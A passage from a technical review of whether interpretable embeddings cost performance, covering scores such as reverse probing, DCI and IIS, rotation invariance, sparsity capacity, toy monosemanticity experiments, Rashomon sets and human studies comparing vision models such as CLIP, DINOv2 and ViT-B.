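where the first term is the uncertainty about an image's cluster and the second is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the labels.

Suppose an embedding forms four equal clusters: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. Without labels, the uncertainty about which cluster an image belongs to is 2 bits. Labels for both colour and shape remove all of it, so the mutual information between labels and clusters is 2 bits. Labels for shape alone leave 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information falls to 1 bit although the embedding has not changed. Laina and colleagues try to limit this problem by using classifiers trained on other datasets to add labels for objects, scenes, materials, textures and photographic style.

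Reverse probing can detect combinations of concepts that ordinary probes miss. If the four clusters lie at the corners of a square, with the two red ones diagonally opposite, no straight line separates red from blue, so a linear probe for colour fails. Reverse probing still gives the full 2 bits of information. This amount rises with the number of clusters, so models must be compared using the same number.

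#### Scores that need known generating factors

With artificial images, one can avoid an incomplete list of concepts, because whoever generates the images knows every factor that varies, such as an object's shape, colour and size. For data of this kind, Eastwood and Williams proposed three scores in 2018, known as DCI, which Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *DCI-ES*, later extended. One trains a model to predict the *K* factors from the *L* dimensions of the embedding. One then records the importance *R*ᵢⱼ of dimension *i* for factor *j*, scaled so that the importances for each factor add up to 1. The scores are:

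- Disentanglement (D) is high when each dimension helps to predict only one factor. For dimension *i* it is 1 + Σⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ log_K *P*ᵢⱼ, where *P*ᵢⱼ is *R*ᵢⱼ divided by the sum of row *i*. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to more important dimensions.
- Completeness (C) is high when a single dimension is enough to predict each factor. For factor *j* it is 1 + Σᵢ *R*ᵢⱼ log_L *R*ᵢⱼ.
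- Informativeness (I) is 1 minus the prediction error.

With two factors, a dimension whose importance is split 90% to 10% between them has a disentanglement of 0.53. If the split is even, the score is 0.

DCI scores the readability of the dimensions separately from the information they hold, which a study of the trade-off needs. For example, if two dimensions hold colour and size separately, disentanglement (D), completeness (C) and informativeness (I) are all 1. Rotating the representation by 45 degrees makes both dimensions matter equally for both factors, so D and C fall to 0 while I stays at 1. Eastwood and colleagues add an explicitness score, which is high when a simple predictor can recover the factors, and a size score, which is the number of factors divided by the number of dimensions.

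Some interpretability scores require a complete list of the factors that generated the images. Ordinary photographs have no such list, so researchers cannot compute these scores for a model like CLIP on the images people use it for.

### Replacing the embedding with concepts

Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability Can Boost Its Interpretability*, measure how much accuracy survives when a classifier receives concepts instead of the embedding. They compute their Inherent Interpretability Score (IIS) as follows:

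1. Collect *M* concepts. These can be phrases that the language model GPT-3 suggests for the classes, or visual concepts made of image patches.
2. Find a direction in the embedding space for each concept. For a group of patches, this is the average of their embeddings. For a phrase, it is the direction that best reproduces CLIP's ratings of how well the phrase fits each image.
3. Project the image's embedding onto every direction by taking inner products, which gives *M* concept values.
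4. Set the weakest share *s* of these values to zero and shrink the rest.
5. Train a linear classifier on the result.
6. Divide its accuracy by the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the original embedding. This ratio is the accuracy retention rate, ARR(*s*).
7. Repeat for several values of *s* and compute the area under the curve.

In symbols,

ARR(*s*) = accuracy from concepts at *s* / accuracy from the embedding, and

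IIS = ∫₀¹ ARR(*s*) d*s*.

For one large vision transformer, accuracy on ImageNet was 87.99% from the embedding and 86.85% from concepts, a retention rate of 98.7%. The following invented example shows the whole calculation for an embedding with an accuracy of 80%:

| Share of concepts removed (*s*) | Accuracy from concepts | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 64% | 0.80 |
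| 1 | about 0% | about 0 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.4625 + 0.34 + 0.04, so the IIS is about 0.84.

Most of this area comes from settings that leave too many concepts for a person to read. Shen and colleagues use 4,751 text concepts for ImageNet, so removing 90% still leaves about 475. Ten or fewer remain only when *s* is above roughly 0.998, which is 0.2% of the range. Accuracy with a readable number of concepts therefore has almost no effect on the score.

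The more important problem for a study of the trade-off is that the score is computed from task accuracy. Dividing by the embedding's accuracy does not remove this dependence. If an embedding gives 5% accuracy and its concepts give 4.9%, the retention rate is 98%, although neither is of much use. Shen and colleagues observed high scores early in training for this reason, but argue that this does not affect the score's use on fully trained models.

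Among trained models, however, higher accuracy can raise the score without making the representation more readable. When an embedding separates the classes cleanly, a classifier can tell them apart from a few rough measurements, even if those measurements mean nothing. Even 4,751 randomly chosen directions would normally preserve all the information in a 768-dimensional embedding before any values are set to zero. Shen and colleagues train with a simplified score that replaces the concepts with unnamed learned directions, and they report that raising it also raises the original score.

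The IIS also does not measure whether individual dimensions are readable. Rotating an embedding rotates the concept directions with it, so the concept values and the score stay the same. Rotation also leaves reverse probing results unchanged, because it preserves the distances that determine the clusters. By contrast, the number of detectors in Network Dissection fell by 80% when Bau and colleagues rotated a layer. An embedding can therefore have a high IIS even if none of its dimensions means anything to a person, so a correlation between IIS and accuracy is weak evidence that readable dimensions are associated with good performance.

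## What theory and toy models say about whether a cost must arise

Rotating an embedding can change which of its dimensions people can interpret without changing its performance on many tasks. Interpretable dimensions therefore don't lower performance just by being interpretable. Performance can still fall if an interpretable embedding loses information, has too few active dimensions, or limits the classifiers that can be built on it.

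### Rotation

An orthogonal matrix *Q* rotates or reflects a space without stretching it. It satisfies *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*, so for any two embeddings *x* and *y*

(*Qx*) · (*Qy*) = *x*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*Qy* = *x* · *y*.

Rotating every representation *x* to *Qx* doesn't change cosine similarities or any ranking of search results based on them. A linear probe with weights *w* gives the same score on *x* as a probe with weights *Qw* gives on *Qx*, so the best achievable accuracy doesn't change either. This holds for probes trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and for probes with a penalty on the squared length of *w*, which rotation preserves. Methods that treat each dimension separately, such as decision trees, can give different results after a rotation.

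Bau and colleagues used rotation to test whether the readable units of an image network are special or whether almost any direction would look meaningful. The 80% fall in detectors mentioned earlier came from randomly rotating the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a network trained to recognise scenes. Partial rotations reduced the number of detectors by less. If the next layer first undoes the rotation, the network's outputs stay the same. They conclude that a representation can discriminate well without being interpretable.

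In *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, Park, Bak and Oh (2017) rotated word embeddings to make their dimensions easier to interpret. Their method comes from factor analysis, which psychologists use to find factors they can name behind questionnaire answers. The method looks for a rotation that leaves each word and each dimension with only a few large values. Before rotation, the top words for one of the 300 dimensions were "mining", "footballer", "population", "laps" and "settled". After rotation, the top words for one dimension were "paintings", "portraits", "painting", "drawings" and "painter".

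The table gives their results for skip-gram embeddings, a form of word2vec. The readability score is the distance ratio described earlier as a substitute for the word intrusion test, so higher is better. An oblique rotation doesn't have to keep the axes at right angles, so it can change the cosines.

| Embedding | Readability score | Word similarity | Meaning analogies | Grammar analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
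| Original | 1.258 | 0.374 | 0.668 | 0.652 |
| Best orthogonal rotation | 1.596 | 0.374 | 0.668 | 0.652 |
| Best oblique rotation | 1.398 | 0.422 | 0.673 | 0.624 |

The orthogonal rotation raised readability and left all three performance scores unchanged, as the algebra requires. Accuracy on four classification tasks changed by at most one percentage point. Park and colleagues used random forests as well as linear-type classifiers, which may explain why accuracy changed at all.

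The evidence for better readability is weaker, because the intruder test had no human participants. The 2021 survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* describes this as unfortunate. The score also ranks a set of sparse embeddings below the original dense ones, although people in Subramanian and colleagues' tests found sparse dimensions much easier to read. The two studies used different sparse methods, so the disagreement is only a reason for caution.

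*Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (Zobnin, 2017) scores a dimension of an embedding highly if similar words have similar values on it. The sum of the scores over all dimensions is the same for every rotation, so rotation can improve one dimension only by making others worse. For example, a two-dimensional embedding might have scores of 81 and 1, which a 45-degree rotation would turn into 41 and 41. However, the measure depends heavily on how widely a dimension's values vary, so a constant total does not mean that people would find every rotation equally readable. In Russian embeddings, concentrating the score in the first few dimensions made some of them clear, including one for foreign words and one for names.

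Rotation can help only if the embeddings have preferred directions. If they were spread evenly in all directions, every set of axes would be equally good. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested for preferred directions by comparing embeddings with randomly rotated copies. It found them in CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet photographs but not in its embeddings of random noise.

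Zhao and colleagues then looked for readable axes with Varimax, a rotation that pushes values towards either zero or large numbers. But their full method does more than rotate:

1. Rescale the rows and columns of the matrix of embeddings.
2. Keep only the *k* directions along which the rescaled embeddings vary most.
3. Rotate these *k* directions with Varimax.

The second step discards information if *k* is smaller than the number of dimensions, but the third is reversible and so discards none. With 50 directions out of 512, zero-shot accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.5% on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against misleading backgrounds, but fell from 81.2% to 78.1% on CelebA, a dataset of faces. Using the readable axes to remove the background concepts on Waterbirds raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 38.1% with the original embeddings to 60.7%.

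Nonlinear recodings can also be reversible. *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) trained invertible networks to turn an image representation into groups of dimensions. Each group stands for a concept, such as smiling, defined by pairs of images that share it. The recoding loses no information, but unlike a rotation, it can change cosine similarities and the accuracy of linear probes. The original network is still used for its task, so its performance does not suffer. This does not show that the recoded representation would work equally well as an embedding.

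Rotating a representation to make its axes readable therefore need not reduce performance on tasks that use cosines or linear probes. However, a fully readable set of axes may not exist, and cannot exist if the representation uses superposition.

### Information and limited data

Many interpretable embeddings are recodings of a dense one. If one computes a recoding *Z* from an embedding *X* alone, then for any label *Y*

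*I*(*Z*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *I* is mutual information, as in reverse probing. This is the data processing inequality. A recoding can at best preserve what the dense embedding contains about the label, and it does so whenever it is reversible. The limit does not apply to an embedding that someone builds by asking questions about the original text, because the answers may contain information that the dense embedding lost.

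The inequality also assumes a predictor that can use all the information it receives. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message that contains the enemy's plans but is useless to someone who cannot decrypt it. The paper therefore defines usable information relative to a set of allowed predictors, and under this definition computation can create usable information.

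A small example shows how this could favour an interpretable embedding. Suppose two independent dimensions are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is "yes" when they differ. Together they determine the label, so they contain 1 bit of information about it. But a logistic regression, a common linear probe, can do no better than give every case a 50% chance, so the usable information for this probe is zero. If a recoding adds a dimension for "the two values differ", the same probe can recover the full bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such a feature adds no information and only makes the existing information easier to use.

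A shortage of labelled examples can have a similar effect. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a restriction on the set of classifiers a learning algorithm can choose from. They split a classifier's error into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best classifier in the set, and estimation error is the extra error from choosing a classifier using limited data. Restricting the set can never lower the approximation error, but it can lower the estimation error.

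Here is an invented example:

| | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classifiers, few examples | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| Interpretable only, few examples | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| All classifiers, 100 times as many examples | 5% | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Interpretable only, 100 times as many examples | 8% | 0.2% | 8.2% |

The standard bound on estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so in the table it is ten times smaller with 100 times as many examples. The interpretable classifier does better with few examples and worse with many. Dziugaite and colleagues add that estimation error can shrink faster when a set of classifiers includes one with almost no error. If only the larger set includes one, the restricted set may have no advantage even on small datasets. This could matter for vision and language, which Rudin describes as problems with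 little noise.

The analysis proves that restricting which classifiers one can build may improve performance, reduce it or make no difference, depending on the data. This applies to embeddings because recoding a dense embedding imposes such a restriction. The analysis assumes that people decide what counts as interpretable without looking at the training examples, which is not true if, for instance, they choose the readable dimensions by checking which ones predict the labels.

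### How much a few active dimensions can hold

Limiting the number of active dimensions also limits how many inputs an embedding can tell apart. If exactly *k* of *n* dimensions are active and each is simply on or off, the number of possible embeddings is the number of ways to choose *k* dimensions out of *n*. The logarithm of this number to base 2 gives the capacity in bits:

| Dimensions | Active dimensions | Capacity |
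|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 bits |
| 1,000 | 10 | 78 bits |
| 10,000 | 10 | 111 bits |
| 1,000 | 20 | 138 bits |
| 1,000 | any number | 1,000 bits |

Making the embedding ten times as wide adds 33 bits of capacity, while doubling the number of active dimensions adds 60. Extra width can therefore make up for sparsity, but only slowly. If each of ten active dimensions can take ten distinguishable strengths, capacity rises by another 33 bits.

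These limits force a loss of performance only when a task needs more information than the embedding can hold. Choosing among 1,000 classes takes at most 10 bits, and giving each of ten million documents its own code takes about 23. Ten active dimensions can hold more than enough information for either task.

Similarity is more demanding. If each input has ten active on/off dimensions, the cosine similarity of two inputs is the number of active dimensions they share divided by ten, so it can take only eleven values. Ranking ten million documents for a query would therefore produce a huge number of ties. Finer distinctions require more active dimensions or ones that vary in strength. Either gives people more to read, so for embeddings of this kind, the conflict between fine-grained similarity and a short explanation is mathematically unavoidable.

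The limiting case is one-hot coding, an embedding with one dimension per word. It preserves the identity of every word, but any two different words have a similarity of zero, so "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "treaty". A linear probe trained on labels for 5,000 words learns nothing about the others, because the two sets share no dimensions. The problem is the lack of shared dimensions, not readability, since a dimension for "animal" would be just as easy to read and would let a probe apply what it learned about cats to dogs.

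### Toy models with readable neurons

Since superposition comes from a shortage of dimensions, a network with enough neurons might give each concept its own neuron. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested this with artificial data in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. Each input contained an average of eight of 512 possible features, and a random projection compressed it into 64 numbers. A small network with one layer of neurons then had to recover the features. Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as monosemantic if, when all the features were tested one at a time, a single feature produced more than 99.9% of the neuron's total response.

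Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same error when trained at different learning rates, but they had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, and five more had two. Training had reached different local minima, which are weight settings that no small change would improve.

Jermyn and colleagues also found a way to steer training towards the readable minima. Each neuron adds a constant, called a bias, to its input and outputs zero if the result is negative. A negative bias therefore makes the neuron output zero for weak inputs, which mostly come from interference between features. When they set the initial biases to about −1, the networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried.

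The effect of making the networks more monosemantic on their error depended on the number of neurons. With 16 to 128 neurons, the more monosemantic networks showed no visible difference from ordinarily trained ones. They did slightly worse with 256 to 512 neurons and slightly better above 512, where neurons outnumbered features. Extra neurons also made the networks more monosemantic but required more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to save computation by removing connections between layers, but the error rose so much that fully connected networks did better for the same amount of computation.

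These experiments show that a network can have monosemantic neurons without giving up accuracy. They do not show that a narrow embedding can be readable, because the network's 64-number input still held all 512 features in superposition, and the readable layer was 16 times as wide as that input.

The result may not carry over to large models, partly because it depends on features being rare. As the average number of features per input approached 64, the networks became more polysemantic, and at about 128 almost no monosemantic neurons remained. Nobody knows how many such features a typical text or photograph contains.

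Another reason is that the artificial features occurred independently, while real concepts often occur together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* identifies such co-occurrence as a cause of polysemantic dimensions. If most photographs of beaches also show the sea, representing both with one dimension gives a shorter code than using two and still reconstructs most images well. In the paper's toy model, the conflict between short codes and separate dimensions comes from the data, so better optimization would not remove it.

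The task in the toy experiments also favoured readable neurons, because the networks had to output the features themselves. A model trained to predict words or match captions doesn't have to output a predefined set of features, and its most useful internal quantities may not correspond to concepts that people know.

### When a simple model is among the best

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) points out that accuracy and interpretability conflict only if none of the accurate models is interpretable. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) examines how likely such a conflict is. It defines the Rashomon set as all models whose training error is within a chosen margin *θ* of the lowest error in the model class. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that belongs to this set.

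Semenova and colleagues' simplest theorem treats the simple models as a random sample from a larger class of 100,000. If 1% of the larger class is nearly optimal and the sample contains 526 models, there is at least a 99% chance that the theorem guarantees the best simple model performs about as well as the best complex one. If only 0.1% is nearly optimal, the sample has to contain 5,156 models. They acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample. They also prove a version without this assumption, but it requires that every complex model has a simple one close to it and that small changes to a model change its error only slightly.

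They then examined 52 datasets, using decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. In every case, as the models became more complex, the lowest training error fell at first, then levelled off while the Rashomon ratio shrank. Beyond that point, extra complexity mostly added bad models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) also found, on 19 datasets, that the share of good models was larger in simpler classes. But these experiments used conventional datasets and classifiers, not learned embeddings.

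A large Rashomon set does not guarantee a readable embedding. Every rotation of a 300-dimensional embedding performs equally well on cosine-based tasks, and specifying a rotation takes 44,850 angles, so the set of equally good embeddings is infinite. But if the embedding relies on superposition, no rotation makes it fully readable. The Rashomon set argument for the existence of a simple model requires simple models to lie close to the good complex ones, and nobody has shown that this holds for readable embeddings.

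Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask a related question about decision trees that combine simple yes/no tests. They prove that, for any yes/no classifier and any suitably simple set of tests, exactly one of three things is true:

- Trees built from the tests cannot always get arbitrarily close to the classifier.
- Trees can get arbitrarily close, but no general limit on their depth follows from the accuracy one wants.
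- Trees of some fixed depth are enough for any desired accuracy and any distribution of the data.

They illustrate this with a classifier that labels points as inside or outside a ball. A decision tree that tests only height cannot reproduce it, because two points at the same height can lie on different sides of the boundary. A tree that can split space along any plane can approximate the classifier arbitrarily well, but may need to be ever deeper as the data concentrate near the surface. If there is a gap between the inside and outside points, a fixed depth is enough.

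For an embedding made of named questions, the performance loss therefore depends on which questions are available. If none of them captures a property that the label depends on, asking more questions of the same kind will not help. The loss would be unavoidable with that set of questions, though someone might later think of a better set. Even in the favourable case, the tree may be unreadable because its fixed depth could be very large.

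A readable model may also exist but be too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules of the form "A or B or C", where each part is a list of conditions that must all hold. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no efficient algorithm can always learn such a rule in that form. But the same rule can be rewritten as a long list of three-part conditions, which an efficient algorithm can learn. With 100 yes/no features, there are up to eight million such conditions. The long version can be just as accurate as the short one, so in this case requiring a readable model makes learning need more computation without lowering the accuracy a model can reach.

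## Comparing models that already exist

Theory doesn't settle whether interpretable embeddings perform worse in practice, so researchers have measured both interpretability and performance in existing models. In recent studies of image models, Shen and colleagues found that more accurate models were more interpretable, but Colin and colleagues found that people understood four newer models less well than an older, less accurate type of model of the same size.

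### Accuracy with concepts in place of the embedding

Shen and colleagues compared 14 networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs: five ResNets, four ConvNeXts, three Swin transformers and two vision transformers (ViTs). Their Inherent Interpretability Score (IIS) is high when a classifier stays accurate with concept values in place of the embedding.

On ImageNet they tried four sets of concepts. Three consisted of image patches, which they used singly, grouped by similarity, or grouped in whatever way gave the best accuracy. The fourth consisted of phrases from GPT-3. They also used phrases on three other datasets: CUB-200, which contains bird species, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small images of everyday things. More accurate models tended to have higher scores in every case, most clearly within one family of networks. These are the results for the ResNets on the bird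 dataset:

| Network | Accuracy | IIS | IIS with best-fitting concepts removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 63.4% | 0.695 | 0.284 |
| ResNet-34 | 64.2% | 0.719 | 0.298 |
| ResNet-50 | 67.0% | 0.766 | 0.340 |
| ResNet-101 | 67.1% | 0.776 | 0.352 |
| ResNet-152 | 68.0% | 0.780 | 0.354 |

Shen and colleagues normally start by removing the concepts that fit an image least. As a check on the method, they reversed the order (last column), and the scores fell by more than half but still rose with accuracy. They conclude that the correlation is a property of the embeddings and does not depend on how one removes concepts. But a list of the concepts that fit a bird least would not help anyone understand the picture, so a score that still rises with accuracy in this case probably reflects how cleanly the embedding separates the species.

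The pattern was less regular between families. The smallest Swin transformer was more accurate on ImageNet than the smaller ViT (81.5% against 80.6%) but kept less of its accuracy when phrases replaced the embedding (96.6% against 97.4%). The larger ViT scored highest on both measures, but it was pretrained on a different image dataset and received larger images, so its advantage over the smaller ViT may not come from model size alone.

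For any one model, retained accuracy fell as Shen and colleagues kept fewer concepts. This is a trade-off only in the weakest sense, since it comes from varying one method's setting. They kept as few as 0.1% of the ImageNet phrases, or about five per image, and report that the more accurate models retained more accuracy at every level. The correlation therefore does not depend only on settings with hundreds of concepts, although those settings contribute most to the overall score. It could still arise from cleaner separation of the classes.

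They also followed a ResNet-50 and a ViT through training. After the misleadingly high initial values described earlier, the score rose with accuracy. This comparison holds the architecture and data constant, but training also improves class separation, which could still explain why the two rose together.

#### The fine-tuning experiment

Shen and colleagues then tested whether raising interpretability would raise accuracy. They trained four of the networks for another 200 passes through ImageNet, adding a second classifier that had to work from a restricted version of the embedding. This version consisted of 200 learned directions, with the weakest 10% of values set to zero for each image. Accuracy rose in all four networks:

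| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.66% | 77.36% |
| ViT-B | 80.58% | 81.07% |
| Swin-T | 81.46% | 81.80% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.42% | 82.63% |

The ResNet-50's IIS also rose, from 0.953 to 0.958, and its embedding became more useful for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of an image. Shen and colleagues conclude that interpretability and accuracy promote each other.

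The experiment gives only weak support for this conclusion, because the original networks had not received the additional training, which may explain much of the improvement. After 100 passes, the ResNet-50 reached 76.62% accuracy with no values set to zero and 77.07% with the weakest 10% set to zero. About two thirds of the improvement over the original 75.66% therefore appeared when the network was not forced to use fewer directions. With 90% set to zero, accuracy was 76.67%, almost the same as with none. The learned directions also had no names, and nobody tested whether people could understand them.

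The correlation is useful for building a classifier on named concepts, whatever its cause. Replacing the smaller ViT with the larger one raised the accuracy of the concept-based classifier from 78.5% to 86.9%.

### How well people understand the features

Colin and colleagues instead tested people to compare six vision transformers. Two of the models, ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S, learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which are trained on broad data for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. All four are about the size of ViT-B.

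The study used 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed its quality checks. Participants either clicked where they expected a feature to appear (localizability) or described it in words, and Colin and colleagues scored these descriptions for plausibility and agreement. The features came from a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on each model's activations, and the last column gives the share of variance in those activations that the SAE reconstructed. The three interpretability scores are medians.

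| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) | Variance reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 71% |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 72% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 80% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 82% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 73% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 90% |

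ViT-B scored higher than every foundation model on all three interpretability measures. The gap in localizability ranged from about 6 points for CLIP and DINOv3 to 15 for DINOv2. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding, since they were most confident about DINOv2, the model whose features they located least well.

The SAEs may account for part of the gap. Colin and colleagues argue that they do not, because the supervised models scored best although their SAEs gave the least accurate reconstructions. But a less complete SAE may leave out the parts of an embedding that are hardest to understand, so participants see only the easier features. Consistent with this, the models' ranking by plausibility is almost the reverse of their ranking by reconstruction accuracy (Spearman correlation of −0.94).

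#### Six models are too few to establish independence

Colin and colleagues then checked which properties of the models went with interpretability. Besides ImageNet classification and segmentation, they used a grouping task, in which one has to tell which parts of an image belong to the same object. The table gives the main correlations:

| Property of the model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
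|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Locality of features | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse agreement with human similarity judgments | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

None of the correlations with task performance is statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is independent of performance, but six models are too few to support that conclusion. With six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.60 runs from −0.95 to 0.41, and for −0.77 from −0.97 to 0.11. These results are compatible with a strong trade-off and with none. The large number of responses makes each model's score more precise but does not make up for the small number of models.

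Models with equal accuracy can differ considerably in how well people understand them. For example, DINOv2 and SigLIP match CLIP on ImageNet accuracy but score about 8 points lower on localizability.

#### The two predictors

Locality is high when a feature responds to a small part of an image. Colin and colleagues measured it on heatmaps of the feature's activity. For a heatmap *x* with *n* pixels, the formula is

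*H* = (√*n* − ‖*x*‖₁ / ‖*x*‖₂) / (√*n* − 1),

where ‖*x*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖*x*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose a heatmap has 100 pixels. If one pixel is active, *H* is 1. If 25 are equally active, it is (10 − 5)/9 ≈ 0.56, and if all 100 are, it is 0. A feature that responds only to a bird's beak gives people something definite to point at and name. One that responds weakly to the bird, the water and the sky leaves them guessing what these have in common.

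The second predictor is a model's agreement with people about broad similarities, for example that a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as which butterfly species look most alike, did not predict interpretability.

The evidence is stronger for locality than for coarse similarity. Colin and colleagues tested eleven properties against three interpretability scores, so one or two of the 33 correlations would probably be significant by chance. Locality's correlation of 0.99 is hard to explain by chance. The coarse-similarity results are only just significant, and the correlations on a second dataset, between 0.60 and 0.71, are not significant. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the two properties may vary together and that six models are too few to separate them.

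Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar effect within networks and found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activity was and how well people understood it. They studied individual units, not SAE features, so the findings do not directly contradict each other. But it remains unclear whether locality itself helps people understand features or just happens to differ between the six models.

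DINOv3, the most hopeful case, was trained explicitly to encourage local features. It scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on localizability and was one of the most capable models in the comparison. Colin and colleagues suggest that such training could improve interpretability, but note that only a direct experiment can show whether it would reduce performance.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both groups compared a supervised ViT-B with a CLIP model of the same type, and they ranked the two models' interpretability in opposite orders. On bird species, Shen and colleagues found that CLIP had both higher accuracy (80.6% against 75.9%) and a higher IIS (0.808 against 0.764). Colin and colleagues found that people located the supervised model's features better than CLIP's (86.0 against 79.7).

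Both rankings can be right. The IIS is higher when predictive concepts can be recovered from an embedding, while localizability and plausibility depend on whether people understand the features that matter most to the model's own predictions. Suppose a direction in an embedding tracks "long beak" well enough to identify wading birds, but the model's strongest features each mix beaks with mud and shallow water. The concept-based classifier would do well, but people would struggle to name the model's strongest features.

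The IIS comparison may also favour CLIP, because the direction for each phrase has to reproduce a CLIP model's ratings, and such directions are probably easier to find in CLIP's own embedding.

Colin and colleagues measure more directly whether people can read a representation, but their participants saw only SAE features, so the results do not show that the dimensions of the original embeddings are readable.

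### Larger models and more data

Because superposition comes from a shortage of dimensions, larger models might be more interpretable. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

They found that larger models and more data did not improve interpretability. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. When the reference images were photographs, though, people correctly predicted the units' responses about 80% of the time for every network. Most differences between networks were not significant, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. When the reference images were synthetic, interpretability appeared to fall as accuracy rose.

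With photographs, Zimmermann and colleagues found no relationship between interpretability and accuracy, so these results do not support the suggestion in their abstract that modern models sacrifice one for the other. The results do not show that all the networks are equally interpretable either, because the flaws of the test described earlier may have hidden real differences. The test also covered units from many layers, while downstream tasks usually use an embedding from the end of the network. In the two CLIP networks, people understood units in later layers better than those in early layers, so an average over layers may not reflect how interpretable the final embedding is.

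Training method made a difference in one case. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors, was significantly easier to interpret from synthetic images than an ordinary ResNet-50.

### What differences between finished models can show

Published models differ in architecture, training data and objective, so the correlation between interpretability and accuracy can depend on which models are compared. Using automatic scores, Dreyer and colleagues found that vision transformers were usually less interpretable, as were smaller and less accurate convolutional networks. Someone who studied only convolutional networks might conclude that interpretability rises with accuracy, but adding accurate transformers could weaken or reverse that relationship.

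Comparisons of existing models can refute sweeping claims. For example, comparing CLIP and DINOv2 refutes the claim that accuracy determines how well people understand a model. But these comparisons cannot show how making a model more interpretable would affect its performance. Testing that requires changing interpretability while holding the rest constant, and there seems to be no such matched comparison for text embeddings.

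### Disentanglement studies

Older research came closer to this design. Researchers wanted to learn disentangled representations, in which each dimension corresponds to one of the factors that generated the data. They mostly used variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few noisy numbers and then reconstruct it. Versions of these models differ in the penalties they add to encourage the dimensions to separate the factors.

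Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 12,000 such models. They combined six methods, six penalty strengths, seven datasets and 50 random starting points, and gave every model the same architecture and ten dimensions. The method and penalty strength together explained 59% of the variation in disentanglement, and the random starting point explained the rest. Because much of the variation was unrelated to any design choice, comparisons among these models are less confounded than comparisons among published models.

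They also proved that no method can find the true factors from images alone without some assumptions about the model and the data. The reason resembles the rotation argument. If two independent factors follow bell curves of the same width, rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new independent factors with the same distribution. Either pair could have produced the same images, so no method can tell from the images which pair is the true one.

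The downstream task was to recover the generating factors with a simple classifier. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, and its variants, models with higher disentanglement scores generally did better. The relationship was weaker or absent on other datasets, such as images of cars. Locatello and colleagues warn that some disentanglement scores may partly measure how much information a representation contains, which would make them correlate with accuracy even if separating the factors did not help.

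They also tested the common belief that disentanglement lets a classifier learn from fewer examples. They divided accuracy after 100 examples by accuracy after 10,000, so a model with accuracies of 60% and 80% would score 0.75. Higher disentanglement did not reliably raise this ratio. They advise caution because the methods often failed to produce well-disentangled representations. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) extends the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets, and draws the slightly weaker conclusion that disentanglement does not necessarily reduce the number of examples needed.

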